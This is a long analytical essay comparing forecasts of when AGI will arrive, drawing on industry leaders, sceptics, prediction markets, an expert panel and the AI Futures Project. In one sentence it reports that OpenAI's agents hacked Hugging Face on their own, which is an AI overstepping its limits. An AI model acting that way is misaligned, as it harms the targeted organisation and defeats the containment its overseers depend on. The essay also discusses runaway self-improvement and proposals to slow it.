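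The dispute is over whether AI can supply new ideas as well as carry out existing ones. Recent events in mathematics favour the leaders with the shortest timelines. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in September, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would achieve something like solving a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054.

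Solving such problems takes original thought, but mathematicians had already stated them precisely, and a proof is much easier to check than a new theory of how minds learn. The Einstein test also requires a hypothesis that nobody has yet written down. AGI may arrive even before Hassabis's window if AI can produce such ideas to improve itself, but Amodei's and Musk's dates are probably too early if it can't.

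### Whether their commercial interests discredit them

All these speakers have a financial reason to say that AGI is near. Investors pay more for a company that seems about to build AGI, and customers are more likely to buy a product that might already qualify. Brockman made his claim while launching a product. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can now use to its advantage without losing anything.

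The objection is most damaging to Huang. TechSpot observes that both times he declared that AGI had arrived, he sounded as if he were trying to sell more chips. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter he discussed in August was $96.2 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, and he told investors that the industry could make more money with more computing power. In his September post, he gave the number of Nvidia chips used to train Astra and the number coming next, but did not explain what Astra could do that made it AGI.

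Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, warned about AI's speed. The company was telling people that its potential market was worth $30 trillion, and predicting a "country of geniuses" helps to justify that figure.

Such an interest is a reason to trust the speakers' word less, especially when they cite results that outsiders can't examine. But it doesn't show that they are wrong, and it doesn't make test scores or published proofs weaker evidence.

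Their defenders can also point out that several of the same people want AI development to go more slowly, which would be surprising if they only wanted to sell more of it. Amodei told CBS that exponential growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*). Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, according to Karpf. Altman said in September that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). Legg also warned that month against letting AI development outrun safety (TVBS, *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI*).

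In December Altman went further, doubting that a company could start full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, and be sure nothing would go wrong for people. He said "we are going to need limits about how fast and how far" it can go, and admitted that this was a hard conclusion for someone naturally in favour of faster technology.

Calls for restraint can also serve a company's interests. A general slowdown would benefit whichever company was ahead, and a company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also claiming that it is powerful. Sacrifices by companies are therefore better evidence of sincerity than statements by their leaders. OpenAI, for example, slowed Astra's release to run extra safety tests after finding that the model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

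*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, follows up Amodei's September proposal. It also supports a legal speed limit on self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. For now, Anthropic is taking a smaller, voluntary first step. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this promise and finds it almost worthless given the danger Amodei himself describes. Two weeks is a small sacrifice, but the wait slows the feedback loop on which Amodei's short timeline depends.

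This defence does not apply to Huang. At the All-In Summit he called predictions of AI catastrophe irresponsible and unscientific, and complained that people were using the idea of self-improvement as a weapon. His announcements deserve the least weight because he has the most direct interest in sales and asks for no slowdown.

The other defence is that company leaders have recently forecast AI better than most people. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, AI researchers and the public mostly expected too little. However, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by 4 September, and four had failed, including one each from Musk, Amodei and Altman.

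The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Ledger has settled very few predictions, selects the most attention-grabbing ones, and counts predictions that come true late as misses. Amodei's failed prediction was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By June 2026, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, which is short of what he predicted but much closer than "missed" suggests.

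Todd's rule of thumb for correcting the leaders' optimism is that what they expect in six months tends to take six to 18 months. Applying this to Amodei's June forecast of one or two years gives a range from mid-2027 to mid-2032. Hassabis's window falls in the earlier half of that range. Todd drew the rule from much shorter forecasts, so it is at best a rough guide over several years.

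## Sceptics who expect AGI later or reject the question

People doubt forecasts like Hassabis's for different reasons. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think today's methods won't produce AGI soon. Andrew Ng doubts that current tests could show whether AGI had arrived. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

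None of these sceptics appears to have replied to the October forecast itself. LeCun spoke on the subject nine days before the Journal's profile came out, and Marcus and Kapoor's group both returned to it in November for other reasons.

Two events in mathematics that autumn challenged the sceptics' views. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results from an unreleased model. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day after the announcement, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers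 had confirmed it.

### Yann LeCun on what text leaves out

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, for his work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to build a different kind of AI at his own company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end. These models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in large amounts of text. LeCun agreed in a spring interview, Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, that they are useful and have a market, but said they would not lead to human-level intelligence.

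LeCun's most concrete argument compares amounts of data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese report of 30 November on a recent interview, gives the calculation. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online. At three bytes per token, this comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of roughly 115 terabytes. The child has thus taken in about as much data by sight as the largest models get from text, which a person would need thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text records only a narrow and abstract part of what people know about the world.

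He wants to build "world models" instead. These systems would learn how the physical world behaves from sensory data such as video, and use that to predict the results of an action before taking it. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he also listed consistent memory and the ability to plan at several levels of detail. A month earlier, Hassabis had named long-term memory and the same kind of planning as missing from current AI.

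LeCun briefly addressed the mathematical results in a speech in Seoul on 12 October, six days after OpenAI's release. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said language models excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most of the real world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he said nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, while a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

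The explanation fits routine calculation better than it fits research. A proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859 is hardly a predictable sequence in any ordinary sense. LeCun repeated his comparison of data in an interview reported ten days after the Riemann proof, and IT之家's account includes no response to the proof. He seems to have treated the autumn's results as what he already expected from language models, without explaining why they could produce mathematics this original.

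The data comparison also has weaknesses. Much of what a child sees changes little from one second to the next, so 100 terabytes of visual data probably contain far less new information than 100 terabytes of text. People blind from birth receive none of these visual data and still develop full human intelligence, though they learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement.

LeCun's conclusion can be true without making Hassabis wrong, because Hassabis didn't predict that a model trained only on text would become AGI. Google's Gemini models also learn from images, sound and video, and Hassabis has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. At Davos in January 2026, when he still expected AGI in five to ten years, he called the systems of the time "nowhere near" it, and Fortune (2026) reported that he and LeCun both doubted that language models were a path to human-level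 intelligence. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has since argued in a paper that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius and need to practise in simulated worlds, according to IT之家.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree mainly about how long the missing work will take. 澎湃新闻 reports that in April Hassabis named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, which Google has the money to ease. LeCun thinks the field needs a different kind of system. 程 quotes fragments of an undated remark in which LeCun hopes that, at best, his side can prove within five years that it is on the right path. If that is an accurate account of his view, he expects AGI well after October 2029. LeCun's company depends on the present approach falling short, so he also has a commercial interest in his position.

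### Gary Marcus on results a computer can check

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has changed his assessment more than LeCun has. In October 2025 he wrote that "anyone expecting the current paradigm to be close to AGI is delusional." He has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods, the explicit rules and logic of ordinary computer programs. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argued in 2026 that the big AI companies had quietly started combining the two, for example in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

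When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it looked like a genuine advance. The organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test had found that Astra wrote a compact symbolic model of each unfamiliar environment it had to work out. Marcus, who had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". But he said nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. As far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten hard tasks in a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024.

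In October, Marcus's main complaint was that OpenAI had not disclosed how its model found the proofs or how often it failed. He therefore thought it impossible to say how far the method would extend beyond mathematics (Marcus, 2026, *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*). The system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", he wrote, or a clever use of Lean that worked nowhere else.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus argued that an AGI would not have needed him. The work also relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that hundreds of people had built over several years. Medicine, business and robotics have no comparable library, and answers in those fields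 usually can't be proved correct quickly. Marcus compared the result to the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

Marcus is right that the proof doesn't establish AGI, but some of these arguments are weaker than they look. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also programs, writes and answers questions on most subjects. Claude needed a mathematician's guidance, but no human had proved the hypothesis alone either. At 17 million lines, the proof is about eight times as long as the mathlib that Marcus describes. If AI can write checked mathematics on that scale, it may be able to build some of the missing libraries for other fields. But it can't make a medical hypothesis provable by logic, so his point about checking still holds.

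Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accepts a similar point about checking but draws a much more alarming conclusion. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him arguing that the methods should work for anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. On this view, AI doesn't have to be good at open-ended work yet, as long as it can improve itself.

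Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, objects to how sceptics respond to such results. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) describes a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that AI will do something, then say after it happens that nobody doubted it, and name a new task that would change their minds. He admits he was once among the deniers. The charge only partly applies to Marcus, who says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other subjects.

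Marcus also quotes the objection that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. In October, Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) had already answered a similar complaint about OpenAI's proofs. He knew of no direct practical uses for them, but was confident that mathematicians who came to understand the new ideas would find some.

Anadolu Ajansı's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026), published on 7 December, reports that Marcus told a technology conference in Dubai that AGI won't arrive in 2027. This latest forecast is modest enough that Hassabis could agree with it, because his own forecast range starts in October 2028. It conflicts more with Shane Legg's estimate of a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, if Marcus and Legg are using the same threshold.

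### Andrew Ng and the problem of definition

Andrew Ng, who helped found the research group Google Brain and now teaches AI to a large online audience, says that he doesn't know when AGI will come, but that people who measure it with today's benchmarks certainly won't be able to tell whether it has. 程 reports this view in one undated sentence.

There is a good case for this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, so it can't cover everything AGI would have to do, and developers can improve a model on those tasks without improving it much elsewhere. Scores also depend on how the developer runs the test. Astra, for example, scored 99% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own supporting software and 63% without it.

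The problem is much older than AI benchmarks. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, notes that the psychologist Edwin Boring conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as psychologists measured it, was simply "what the tests test". Brock adds that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected about 70 expert definitions of intelligence, no two quite alike. He himself objects that people in AI talk about amounts of intelligence without having shown that it comes in amounts. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites scholarship showing that the "general" in AGI is disputed too. LeCun dislikes the term because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialised.

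These disputes have become more practical since AI companies began announcing AGI. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September) that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has shifted. A company can now choose a definition that its newest product already meets.

However, a forecast that uses a vague term can still be meaningful if the forecaster defines it. Legg helped collect those 70 definitions and still gives a probability, because he says which threshold he means. Hassabis has partly clarified his own forecast by keeping to one definition and proposing the Einstein test. Unlike the benchmarks Ng criticises, that test wouldn't produce a percentage that people could interpret either way.

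In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about education, gives a more practical answer. The day after Astra's launch, he judged the model to be "Proto-AGI", an advance that fell short of AGI. He thinks the distinction hardly matters to schools, because an AI that can do most homework undermines the assumptions behind homework, and teachers have to respond before anyone agrees on a definition.

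Ng's argument also doesn't support the view that AGI will come late. If benchmarks can't show that AGI has arrived, they can't rule it out either, and a government that waits for a clear signal might never get one.

### Geoffrey Hinton on superintelligence

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, said in an interview on 24 September, four weeks before the profile, that superintelligence might take another five to ten years, according to 程. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, which is a later stage than the one Hassabis forecast. Lists of forecasts can make Hinton look like a sceptic because his range is longer than Hassabis's.

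Hassabis and Hinton could both be right. Hinton's range for superintelligence runs from September 2031 to September 2036, so if AGI arrived within Hassabis's window, superintelligence would follow about two to eight years later. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly are the most likely to dispute this, because they expect a much shorter gap. Hinton is also worried about AI's risks. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, notes that LeCun is the only one of the three prizewinners who isn't deeply worried about them.

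### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on the pace of change

Kapoor and Narayanan are best known for the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. They later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

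On 10 November 2026, three weeks after Hassabis's forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation called STABL. In the announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to "continue improving quickly". Unlike the AI laboratories, they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than the speed of technical progress will.

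They explain this with a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects on society. They say many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. The opposite corner holds people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. The missing quadrant is for people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and the three think too few people work there.

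Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may design new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want to ask whether trials could become faster too, for instance by doing more of the testing in computer simulations. Hassabis's own company, Isomorphic Labs, was still preparing for its first human trial five years after he founded it. A drug that an AGI designed in 2028 would still have to go through trials after that, unless regulators had changed how they work.

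This disagreement with Hassabis is larger than the one about the date. The Decoder quotes him in May predicting a change "10 times the industrial revolution" and ten times as fast, and 澎湃新闻 reports that he summed it up at Stanford as a century of change in a decade. Kapoor and colleagues use almost the same prediction, made by other AI executives, as their example of ignoring the obstacles.

They also question the evidence that AI can automate AI research, on which the shortest timelines depend. Most tests of this use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has improved very rapidly at them. But Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks, where part of the work is deciding what counts as success. When their project CRUX had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. The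 results are good evidence about the agents tested, but they came out in July, so those agents were older than GPT-6 Astra. The group plans to repeat the experiment regularly with newer models.

Narayanan had set out more of the reasoning in September, in a comment on Anthropic's figures for how much of its own development AI now does. He warned against assuming that delegating tasks to AI amounts to automating them, or that automation would then lead to faster progress and runaway self-improvement. He cited software as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode and programmers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need people. Narayanan expects humans to keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, which would slow progress and help people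 stay in control. His group had also found weaknesses in AI's creativity and judgement, but he didn't base his argument on them because he conceded that they might disappear soon.

The most serious reply is that some changes don't have to wait for slow institutions. AI research takes place in a few companies that are eager to automate it and need nobody's permission. If Yudkowsky is right that enough of this research is testable, AI could advance far beyond AGI while hospitals and courts were still adapting to the models of 2026. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the belief that superintelligence would then transform the world very quickly, whereas electricity took decades to do so. He thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this belief as charlatanism, partly because many well-informed people take it seriously.

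The economist Joshua Gans expects disruption to spread well before that. The day after OpenAI's October release, Gans (2026) wrote in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths* that nearly every knowledge worker would probably face, "over the next year or so," what mathematicians were facing. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because OpenAI could publish proofs without a licence, a trial or a customer, and a computer could check them. Tax advisers and surgeons work under laws and liabilities that a better model does not remove. Most professions may feel threatened within a year, as Gans expects, without having changed by then.

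Slow adoption also protects people less well against misuse and accidents than against sudden changes at work. Forlini recalls that in July OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. No institution had to reorganise before that could happen. LeCun blames badly designed containment for the incident and considers such failures entirely preventable. Kapoor and colleagues accept that capable models will be widely available and want society to become more resilient to them. The date still matters a good deal for these harms because it limits how long people have to build that resilience.

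## How forecasters, surveys and prediction markets compare

Hassabis named the years in which he expects AGI but didn't say how confident he is in them. Prediction markets, forecasting platforms and expert panels attach probabilities to dates, and their latest figures range from 2027 to about 2050. Part of that spread comes from people answering different questions, such as whether a company will announce AGI or whether a system will pass a list of tests. But the widest gap is between two groups that use similarly demanding definitions and disagree about how fast AI will improve.

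### Markets on an OpenAI announcement

People in a prediction market trade contracts that usually pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents implies a probability of roughly 12%. The two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, offer contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI.

In spring 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, a 26% chance before 2028 and a 44% chance before 2030. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page in the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet, which carries the contracts, also gives the rules for resolving them. A contract resolves to yes if OpenAI announces AGI by the deadline, with OpenAI itself as the deciding source.

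Polymarket's contract on an announcement before 2027 stood at 12% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, and people had traded only $78,000 on it in total. The price had hardly changed since late 2025, when The Information reported that the two markets gave 11% to 15% for an announcement in 2026. At that time, bets on OpenAI's newest model had just reached nearly $10 million, more than a hundred times what people had traded on the AGI contract by June. In a market this small, few traders have enough at stake to correct a wrong price.

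The wording of these contracts leaves room to dispute whether Greg Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" in September was an announcement. A trader who had bet on yes could argue that it was, and one who had bet on no could answer that Brockman made no formal declaration. ClearMarket notes that Polymarket accepts several sources without a rule for choosing between them, which makes such a dispute harder to settle.

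A company can announce AGI without having built it, and Google could build AGI while OpenAI announces nothing, so these prices are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability that Hassabis is right.

### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus is a forecasting site that combines many people's estimates, usually without money at stake. Its main AGI question asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The Longterm Wiki's copy of the site from early 2026 shows an estimate of August 2032 from about 1,800 forecasters.

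Tests decide this question, regardless of what a company calls its product. The Decoder explained in 2023 that the system must pass as human in a conversation with someone actively trying to expose it as a machine. It also needs expert knowledge in many fields and enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions or a demonstration. A single system must do all of this and be able to explain its actions.

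The robotics requirement could delay a positive answer for years after AI had mastered office work. The Metaculus question is otherwise easier to satisfy than Hassabis's definition, because none of its tests requires an original discovery, as his Einstein test does. A system could meet the Metaculus criteria in 2032 and still fall short of his definition, or it could reach his standard in everything but robotics before meeting those criteria.

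The Metaculus estimate has also changed surprisingly little since The Decoder's 2023 report. In the year before the report, it moved from mid-2057 to October 2031. By early 2026 it was only ten months later than October 2031, despite some of the fastest progress in the history of AI. Either forecasters had already allowed for that progress in 2023, or they think it has done little for the hardest parts of the question.

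Traders on Manifold, a play-money market, were evenly split in late 2025 on whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036, according to The Information, which describes AGI as a system as smart as a person. A question that broad leaves much more to the judgement of whoever settles it than a list of tests does, and traders lose no real money by answering carelessly.

### The expert panel

The latest large survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of forecasting geopolitical events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The respondents included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also taken part in the first round in 2025.

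The institute's definition of AGI is unusually exact. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

Panellists first estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did, and the medians were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts put a quarter of their probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

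The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which makes the experts look more confident than they are. If a typical expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, assuming it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, the overall chance by 2039 is 20%. On the same basis, the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers. The 2050 date is also an estimate of when a majority will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

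Experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter to society at least as much as the invention of agriculture did, well above the roughly 20% they gave AGI by 2039. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second comes from medians, but they suggest that some experts expect AI to transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

### The AI Futures Project

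The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. The first is Automated Coder, when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The next is Superhuman AI Researcher, when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group also forecasts when AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, the milestone closest to Hassabis's AGI.

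In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave each author's median date for Automated Coder, which was November 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. By 10 November their views had changed sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

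Lifland and colleagues think the November milestone might well arrive within 14 months. It demands at least as much ability as the expert panel's AGI, which the typical panellist doubted would arrive within 13 years. The panel answered six months earlier, before the autumn's results in mathematics, but half a year of news is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to speed up its own development so much that the remaining problems are solved quickly.

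Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. The probability of that was below 4% even in their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old.

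They checked the result with several simpler methods. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research and development that AI now handles gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027, while extending people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

The forecast is still fragile. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the usual pace, and a figure near the bottom of that range would remove most of the surprise. Some of the checks use data from the same company, so their agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development,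 although they want companies and governments to slow it.

Kokotajlo's estimates have changed a lot before. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces his median for AGI from about 2070 in 2018 to about 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. His later forecasts for Automated Coder, an easier milestone, were less optimistic. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and it had moved earlier again by August. Revising openly is good forecasting practice, but revisions this large are a reason not to treat the newest date as settled.

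| Forecast | Date | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Spring 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027; 26% before 2028; 44% before 2030 |
| Polymarket | 3 June 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 12% before 2027 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including robotics | August 2032 |
| Manifold | Late 2025 | AGI, loosely as smart as a person | Even odds before or after 2036 |
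| Expert panel | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

### The weeks around 21 October

The market and platform figures all date from before July, so they can't show whether Hassabis's October forecast changed anyone's mind. There is little reason to expect it moved the OpenAI contracts, because an estimate from the chair of Google DeepMind gives traders almost no information about what OpenAI will announce.

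Only the AI Futures Project has figures from both before and after the profile. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, all six authors thought 2027 was likely. They said METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

Other news would make it hard to attribute any movement that week to Hassabis. OpenAI's mathematical results had come out on 6 October, and two days later the investor Nathan Benaich published his annual *State of AI Report*, whose nine predictions for the coming year ended with "AGI 2027". In the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks how anyone will grade that prediction, because it is the only one of the nine without a definition. Benaich does grade his own predictions, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

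### Hassabis's window as a set of probabilities

Hassabis's forecast is easier to compare with these figures when expressed as probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that his belief follows a bell curve centred on April 2029, the middle of his window.

The implied chance of AGI by the end of 2028 depends on how much probability Hassabis places on the window. If the window covers the middle 50% of a bell curve, the standard deviation, a measure of the curve's width, is about 0.74 years. The end of 2028 is roughly 0.3 years, or 0.41 standard deviations, before the centre, which gives a 34% chance. If the window covers the middle 80%, Hassabis is more certain, so the standard deviation falls to 0.39 years and the chance to 22%.

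| Chance of AGI | Window holds the middle 50% | Window holds the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| By the end of 2028 | 34% | 22% |
| By the end of 2029 | 83% | 96% |

On either reading, AGI is more likely to arrive after 2028 than by the end of it.

Under even the wider curve, AGI has only a 4% chance of arriving before 2028. Shane Legg puts the chance of minimal AGI by then at 65%, but that is a much lower threshold. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 35% to 65% for the same period conflicts much more directly with Hassabis's forecast, because its milestone is about as demanding as his. Hassabis's forecast is still moderate compared with those of people who expect AI to automate AI research in 2027.

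Hassabis's forecast looks bold compared with the others. The wider curve puts almost 80% of his probability on 2028 and 2029. Kalshi's spring prices implied only an 18% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in those two years, and the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI before 2039.

A bell curve probably overstates Hassabis's confidence that AGI will arrive by the end of 2029, because it assumes AGI is as likely to come late as to come early by the same amount. Forecasters who spell out their uncertainty usually allow for much longer delays. In August, Lifland gave Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, two and a half years before his median, and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070, about 40 years after it. If Hassabis's private estimate has a similarly long tail, his probability of AGI by the end of 2029 is well below 83%.

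### How recent forecasts have fared

One way to choose between these groups is to check how well each has predicted AI so far. On 24 October, three days after the profile, Todd did this for superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. He had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, so many of his comparisons use the same questions its experts answered.

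| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
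| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third measure is METR's time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. The panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

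Todd's forecasts for both tests in the table were higher than most but still far too low. He blames two mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%, so a model that seems stuck near zero can soon pass most of a test.

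Ajeya Cotra of METR describes a similar experience in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best result at that point was about five hours. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, though the test had so few long tasks that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. She already thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

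Aggressive forecasters have been only partly right, however. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that estimate to about 75%, and in August the group put it at 70% to 90%. They calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The exception was revenue, which exceeded the scenario's forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

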